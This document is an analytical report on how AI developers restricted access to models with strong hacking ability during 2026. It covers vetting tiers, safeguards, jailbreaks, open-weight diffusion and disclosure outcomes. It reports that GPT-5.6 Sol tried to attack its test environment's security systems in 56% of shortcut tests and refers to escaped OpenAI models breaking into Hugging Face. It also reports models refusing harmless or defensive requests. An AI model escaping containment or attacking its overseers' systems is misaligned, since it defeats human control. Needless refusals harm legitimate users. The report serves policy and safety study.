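*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests that AI companies copy the "Know Your Customer" checks that other businesses use, and compare their users against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists. Such lists include only people who have already come to somebody's attention. An attacker could also apply under a false identity, take over an approved firm's account, or get a job at an approved firm. Vetting is better at establishing who users are than what they will do with an exploit, so the company still has to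 monitor how they use the model.

The capabilities a vetted user gains depend on how the company built its safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs to screen requests. Its lower tier for vetted users, Daybreak Blue, removed this outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model on advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or chaining several exploits together. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the screening on and only 2% with it off, because the model itself still refused. Blue was still useful for more ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. For the higher tier, Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of the advanced requests. Anthropic relies more on outside screening, so it can sell one underlying model in two versions and lift some of the safeguards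 for selected customers.

A company can also give people the results of a dangerous capability without letting them use the model directly. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers have its restricted model scan their code for vulnerabilities. They get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. This seems right, but a list of unpatched flaws would also help an attacker, so the arrangement is safe only if customers cannot submit code that belongs to somebody else.

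### A public service with monitoring

When a company opens a model to every customer, it can no longer choose its users, but it can still monitor them, close their accounts and tighten the safeguards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. This helps it spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI makes its models more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk.

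Some users will try to get around the safeguards with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them on a large scale.

Competitors can also copy a model without access to its weights. They send it a huge number of requests and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to its Claude models. The copy need not have any safeguards. Blocking requests for exploits on the public model leaves competitors few exploits to train on, but this protects the capability only partly. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill with code, and competitors can still collect plenty of ordinary programming answers.

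### Open weights

A company loses all of this control once it publishes a model's weights, and users may need hardly any skill to remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. The developer can therefore restrict a capability only before publication, by choosing what to train the model on and whether to publish it.

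### Choosing what to restrict

Any restriction prevents some misuse and also some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think a company or government should restrict a capability when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it.

One way to judge whether other measures are enough is to trace a misuse from the capabilities it requires, through the way it causes harm, to how others can respond. An AI model is often only one of the things a wrongdoer needs. Somebody who has used AI to design a poison still needs the chemicals, and governments can control those without restricting the model. Hacking offers fewer chances to intervene, because an attacker with a working exploit may need little more than an internet connection. The main alternative to restricting the model is to patch the flaw, which takes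 time. The case for restricting a capability is therefore stronger for hacking than for many other misuses.

The restriction must also be targeted, which is harder to achieve. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Safeguards have improved since then but still cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's escaped models, Anthropic's models refused to help, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

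Companies find out what a model can do by testing it. One test of Mythos Preview used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Anthropic's previous best model had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release in the summer of 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting known flaws. Since Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

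These results are strong evidence of what a model can do in a laboratory. They don't rule out other dangers, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that misuses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee. Companies therefore have to keep testing after release.

A company also has to decide which result is bad enough to act on. OpenAI wrote its rules down in advance, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

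- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company that is eager to launch to explain away an awkward result. Someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. OpenAI dealt with this by acting as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, without waiting to confirm it.

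Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without relying on such a threshold. According to a footnote in the model's system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The company held it back because of the model's hacking ability. This flexibility helped because the written rules did not require a delay, but it is also a weakness because a company can lift a voluntary restriction at its own discretion.

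Without a published threshold, outsiders have more reason to suspect a publicity stunt, as they did with GPT-2. In Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the independent software developer Simon Willison concludes that the caution was probably justified, though he acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. His best evidence came from people with no stake in Anthropic's launch, such as Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel. Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good.

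### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April. The programme began with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The new group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications.

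In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a public release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. A week later, on 9 June, it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, and described its safeguards as robust enough for release. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because in early June Anthropic was describing safeguards that would be both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and handed most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic admitted that they would also catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

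On the same day, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarked on how quickly the company had gone from treating such a model as too disruptive for the public to selling a version of it. The change took only nine weeks, but releasing two versions let Anthropic sell the model to the public while still restricting its hacking ability.

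Access to both models stopped on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on them, and Anthropic later restored it. In August the company began offering the code scans described above. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for models with fewer restrictions. The programme had offered a single level of access to less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it now has three tiers and includes the Mythos models. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

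### Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. This went further than Anthropic's restriction in April because it also restricted OpenAI's own researchers. Much of the work was still paused on 18 August.

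The Hugging Face break-in also caused some of the delay. After it, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its training computers. It paused its largest training run for longer, until 28 August. Astra had no part in the break-in, but a model better at hacking than the ones responsible would have been more dangerous in the same conditions.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company had done in the meantime. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside screening and account monitoring have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking exercises with tempting shortcuts that involved attacking the surrounding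 security systems. With the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after one particular incident, and the next incident may be different.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Organisations in Daybreak got it first, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Business and Pro customers began getting it a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. A one-day head start gave the Daybreak organisations far too little time to repair anything.

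OpenAI's most important restriction was to give Astra's strongest hacking functions only to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure. The group included the US government, and OpenAI declined to name the others. It planned to extend the functions to Daybreak Blue members once it was confident the safeguards were right. It warned everyone else that Astra might slow down or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

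### Where the two programmes stand now

By late November 2026 Anthropic had reached version 5.2 of both models. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, is available only to vetted organisations, which apply through the Cyber Verification Program or a similar one for life scientists. The price of input has fallen from $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for Mythos Preview to $8. Access has become more systematic, but eight months after the first announcement Anthropic still does not offer the full hacking ability to the public.

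OpenAI's rules in late November depended on both the user and the model. In the table, "reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests than it does for the public.

| Tier | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Standard | Standard | Standard | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Reduced | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Standard | None |
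| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Even an approved user must turn on reduced refusals for each piece of work. An organisation that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's developer interface must connect from internet addresses it has registered. OpenAI has only partly carried out its September plan to extend Astra's advanced functions to Daybreak Blue. Independent researchers with Blue approval and small companies that have not qualified for Red still get the same Astra as the public. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI requires Red approval from everyone.

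## What can be done with the time a delay buys?

People can prepare for a dangerous capability by discouraging its misuse, by stopping misuse from causing harm, and by lessening the harm once it has begun. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls these three kinds of preparation avoiding, defending and remedying. The post's example is an AI system that writes convincing scam emails. The police could visibly enforce the law against scammers, email companies could improve their spam filters, and insurers could repay the victims. These measures all act outside the model, so they still help when a criminal uses a model with no safeguards.

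The same scheme fits hacking and man-made pandemics.

| Kind of measure | Against hacking | Against a man-made pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Police trace and prosecute criminal hackers | Laboratories vet staff who handle dangerous pathogens |
| Defend | Software makers patch flaws | DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders |
| Remedy | Victims restore their files from backups | Health services use stockpiled drugs and vaccines |

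The post compares this kind of adaptation to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept rising. This suggests that adaptation can work but may take longer than a short delay allows, since public complaints about car safety had peaked about five years earlier, in 1965. A delay of a few months is most useful for work that people already know how to do, such as patching software, which Project Glasswing tried on a large scale.

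### From suspected flaws to patches

While its partners searched their own software, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on open-source code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic published the results so far on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch.

| Step | Number of flaws |
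|---|---|
| Mythos Preview suspects a flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rates it high or critical | 6,202 |
| People check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| They agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers receive a report of a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that were sent unchecked because some maintainers had asked for the model's findings directly. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

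The model was right often enough to be useful. About 91% of the flaws people checked were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Confirming and fixing flaws was slower than finding them. A model can search thousands of programs at once, but a person had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Somebody who knew the code then had to design a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time. They were already dealing with many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

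Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were still well within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. And the reports were adding to the work of people who were already overworked.

### What had changed by November

Later figures make it possible to test the first of those reasons. The fairest comparison covers flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, which Anthropic had just put online. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

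| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled. By November, the 90 days had long since run out for everything reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by then, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch. The true figure may be lower, because some reports were duplicates and maintainers had decided not to fix others. Even so, the early date of the May count explains only part of the shortfall.

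Critics have made the result look worse than it is. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, puts the number of fixes at just 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though neither measures how many users have installed the patches.

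VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, also points out that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. The rise mostly reflects a clean-up of Anthropic's records, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of one of the company's own findings. Garrity instead takes the rise as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue.

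Garrity is also sceptical about the danger, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence, since maintainers usually get a chance to patch a flaw before anyone publishes it, and a successful repair programme would also result in few exploited vulnerabilities.

His criticism of the burden on maintainers is much stronger. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without waiting for a person to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had more than 29,000 suspected flaws by then and had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious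 flaws. Maintainers get the findings sooner, but they have to check them themselves.

Handling reports of flaws has been a lot of work for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because they were receiving too many reports from all sources. Anyone can now read about those flaws before curl has a patch.

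### Companies that repaired their own software

Glasswing's partners had an easier job because they employ the people who know their code. By late May they had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

The clearest evidence of repairs comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

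The total of 10,000 counts flaws found, and Anthropic gave no matching total for flaws repaired. Outsiders cannot check the figure either, since companies often patch their own products without publishing the details. The contrast with open-source projects is still plausible. Companies using Anthropic's publicly available models on their own code also patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched by then.

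Anthropic has since moved some of its effort from finding flaws to fixing them. By June many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, as Anthropic reported when it expanded the programme. In August the company promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits pay for using a model, which can draft patches, but maintainers still have to find time to review them.

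### How much of this required Mythos Preview?

If older models could have found the same flaws, defenders did not need to wait for early access to a restricted one. In June 2026 Epoch AI collected the public evidence on how large an advance Mythos Preview was. It combined about 15 tests of hacking ability into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

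Harder tests showed a difference between the two models. Some sceptics had seen little difference, but Epoch AI found that they had often been looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up, in a field that was already improving rapidly. In one of the institute's simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded in any.

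Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no public test was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so part of the increase may have come from people searching harder. Epoch AI also notes that the count leaves out flaws that nobody has made public yet.

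Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one. Mythos Preview also reported five vulnerabilities in curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, but only one was real, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

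Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The advantage in judgement now looks doubtful. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

The delay was valuable because it kept Mythos Preview, a much better tool for building exploits, away from attackers. But defenders could have started much of the searching for vulnerabilities earlier with models they already had, and many of them would have run into the same shortage of people to write patches.

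### The PHP emergency

A patch protects users only after they install it, and attackers may hear about the flaw first. In October 2026 this nearly caused a disaster with PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two critical flaws could each let an attacker run commands on those sites' servers without logging in.

An outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Every option risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The work stalled and restarted for months. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI in 2026.

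The researchers told the PHP team privately, and most of what followed went as coordinated disclosure should. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives the dates:

- **27 August:** The team opened a private advisory describing the flaw.
- **25 September:** A developer submitted the first version of a fix.
- **18 October:** The developers finished it, having changed 390 files.
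- **20 October:** Screenshots of the advisory and of an attack tool appeared online, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real.
- **21 October:** PHP released the patch, a day earlier than planned.

The two flaws stayed secret for almost eight weeks, long enough to write a difficult patch. Two days before the planned release, the secrecy broke down because word had spread outside the PHP team. For about a day, attackers knew there was something to look for while users had no official patch. The rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about much else. The most common advice was to switch off a particular setting, which helped against only one of the flaws.

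Many operators were not ready even when the patch arrived. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, while others found temporary protections. *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Helme, 2026) describes three that one web service put in place in the hours before the patch.

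Attackers may have known even earlier, since Amazon recorded an attempt to use one of the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began soon after the release and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. One supplier, Chainguard, sent fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive cited reports of attacks as the reason. ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. Their accuracy matters because secrecy stops protecting users once attackers know about the flaw. But an early fix for some customers can show attackers where the flaw is while everyone else remains exposed.

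Operators largely averted a wave of mass break-ins. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mild outcome cannot settle that question, because the alarm itself prompted many operators to patch quickly or disconnect their sites.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language's development, has asked companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security. More staff might have fixed the flaw in 2024, when there was no emergency. The thousands of minor flaws in Anthropic's backlog pose the same danger, because a flaw that looks harmless today may become serious when a better model finds a way to exploit it. Two Glasswing partners have already seen Mythos Preview combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

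### What months can achieve in biology

Biological defences take longer to build than software patches. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccine that December. No earlier vaccine for a new disease had been developed so quickly, and this one depended on years of research into related viruses. Manufacturers then needed many more months to supply most of the world. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine to be ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that target would require years of advance work on prototype vaccines and factories.

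Defenders can't prepare a specific vaccine against a virus that nobody has designed yet, whereas a software flaw already exists, and the model that could exploit it can help find it first. In biology, a short delay is therefore more useful for general defences than for specific ones. General defences include buying protective masks, monitoring sewage for new diseases and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can buy masks within months if factories have spare capacity, but a monitoring network takes longer because it needs laboratories and trained staff.

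Progress on vaccines in 2025 was mixed at best. In January the US government awarded the vaccine maker Moderna about $590 million to develop flu vaccines using mRNA, a technology that lets developers quickly redesign a vaccine for a new virus. The government cancelled the award in May, and in August it began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. In December CEPI replaced a small part of this money by agreeing to pay up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to further negotiations.

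AI companies acted faster, mainly by restricting their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Fable 5's restrictions on biology questions followed in June 2026. These safeguards extend the delay, but others have to build the defences.

Checking DNA orders is one of the few biological defences that could improve within months. Someone who wants to make a virus from its published genome can order pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but most countries do not legally require this. The United States had planned to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those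 rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making such checks compulsory in the EU. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do the same in the United States.

The screening software has already been patched, much as other software is when someone finds a flaw. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, discovered that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They told the software's makers and worked with them confidentially on a patch for about ten months. They then published the result in *Science* in October 2025, limiting access to the most sensitive details. On average, the patched software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. As with PHP, the patch protects only where people use it, and customers can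 still order from suppliers that don't screen at all.

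## Whom does a delay hold back, and for how long?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to chosen partners. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that builds working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview does. A developer decides when to release its own model, but the delay ends for each group when it gets a comparable capability another way. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a model. Most criminals have to wait until somebody publishes one, and so do many of the volunteers and small organisations that need to defend themselves.

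### Why a capability gets cheaper after its first appearance

Matching last year's best model costs less every year, even though training the best model in the world costs more. Toner treats the adaptation buffer as temporary because of this falling cost, and observes that a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why the cost of training a model to a given level falls over time. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more calculations. Researchers also find better training methods, so a model needs fewer calculations to reach the same level. The two gains multiply. If chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective each year and training methods twice as efficient, the cost of training an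 equally good model falls to a third each year. A model that first cost $100 million to train would cost less than $4 million three years later.

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of this. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of any given ability. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most. Those companies therefore tend to reach each new capability first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread. A company like Anthropic will probably see the next dangerous capability early, but its lead doesn't stop the previous one from spreading.

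Toner expects defenders with the newest model to be able to stop attackers who have an older one in some cases, but wouldn't rely on a lasting lead alone, as some people would. A better model can find a flaw and draft the patch, but the server stays vulnerable until someone installs it.

Followers also know that the capability is possible and can train for it directly. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

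### How long it took to match Mythos Preview

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it three weeks later, according to Aesop Academy (2026), which summarises a report by the investment firm Air Street Capital. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) counts the two models, both from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was scoring higher than Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

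OpenAI also restricts its specialised cyber models, so attackers probably gained little from this at first. But it meant that within a month Anthropic's delay depended on OpenAI's caution as well as its own.

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

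Researchers at Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had expected attackers to get "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, of 100 tasks using open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had both scored zero.

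Differences this small could easily be chance, so the two tests cannot show which model is better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but in making the comparison it also admitted that its own head start was over. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

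GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that it scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so its score matches the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up at building exploits while still trailing in other kinds of hacking.

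The length of the lead also depends on when you start counting. Open weights arrived about six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, a little under five months after Anthropic announced it, and 11 weeks after the company released Fable 5, its first public model of the same class. Apart from the few partners who got the model before the announcement, outside defenders had at most five months to prepare, and many had much less.

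### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's July study gives the most detail on how far open-weight models lag in hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a finished program does, and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

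The open models did less well in the simulated company network of about 20 machines, where AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so success in them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

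AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the new figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the jump closed models made in April. The open models in that study were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

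CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it well below the strongest closed American models. According to Aspen Digital, AISI and CAISI together tested the next Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models.

Other researchers have measured general ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and its figure in the table below is the average gap since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, the latest figure for models small enough to run on a home computer is from August 2025.

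| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | A long simulated attack | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| Barry | An index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 months |
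| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, models that fit on a consumer chip | A year or less |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. The lag looks four months shorter on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because some developers train on the public questions or very similar ones. It also looks shorter on short tasks than on long ones. A real break-in is a long task against an unfamiliar target, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for break-ins.

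For somebody worried about misuse, only a model's ability matters, but some estimates of how far followers lag measure the computing power used in training instead. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, notes that Epoch AI's index once gave an average lag of about three months, while its earlier analysis of training computing power gave about 15 months. Both can be right, because followers who find more efficient methods can match a model's ability long before they can match the computing power that went into it.

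All these figures measure how long open models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another general index in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60. After the leading model improves suddenly, the measured lag can stay short for months because no open model has had time to match the new level.

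The time to reach a fixed level is the right measure for a company withholding one model. That time varies, and an average of four months could include some capabilities that spread in weeks and others that take a year.

### Models that run on one consumer chip

A model's weights are much less useful to people who cannot run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even with the common practice of compressing each to half a byte, they would fill 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

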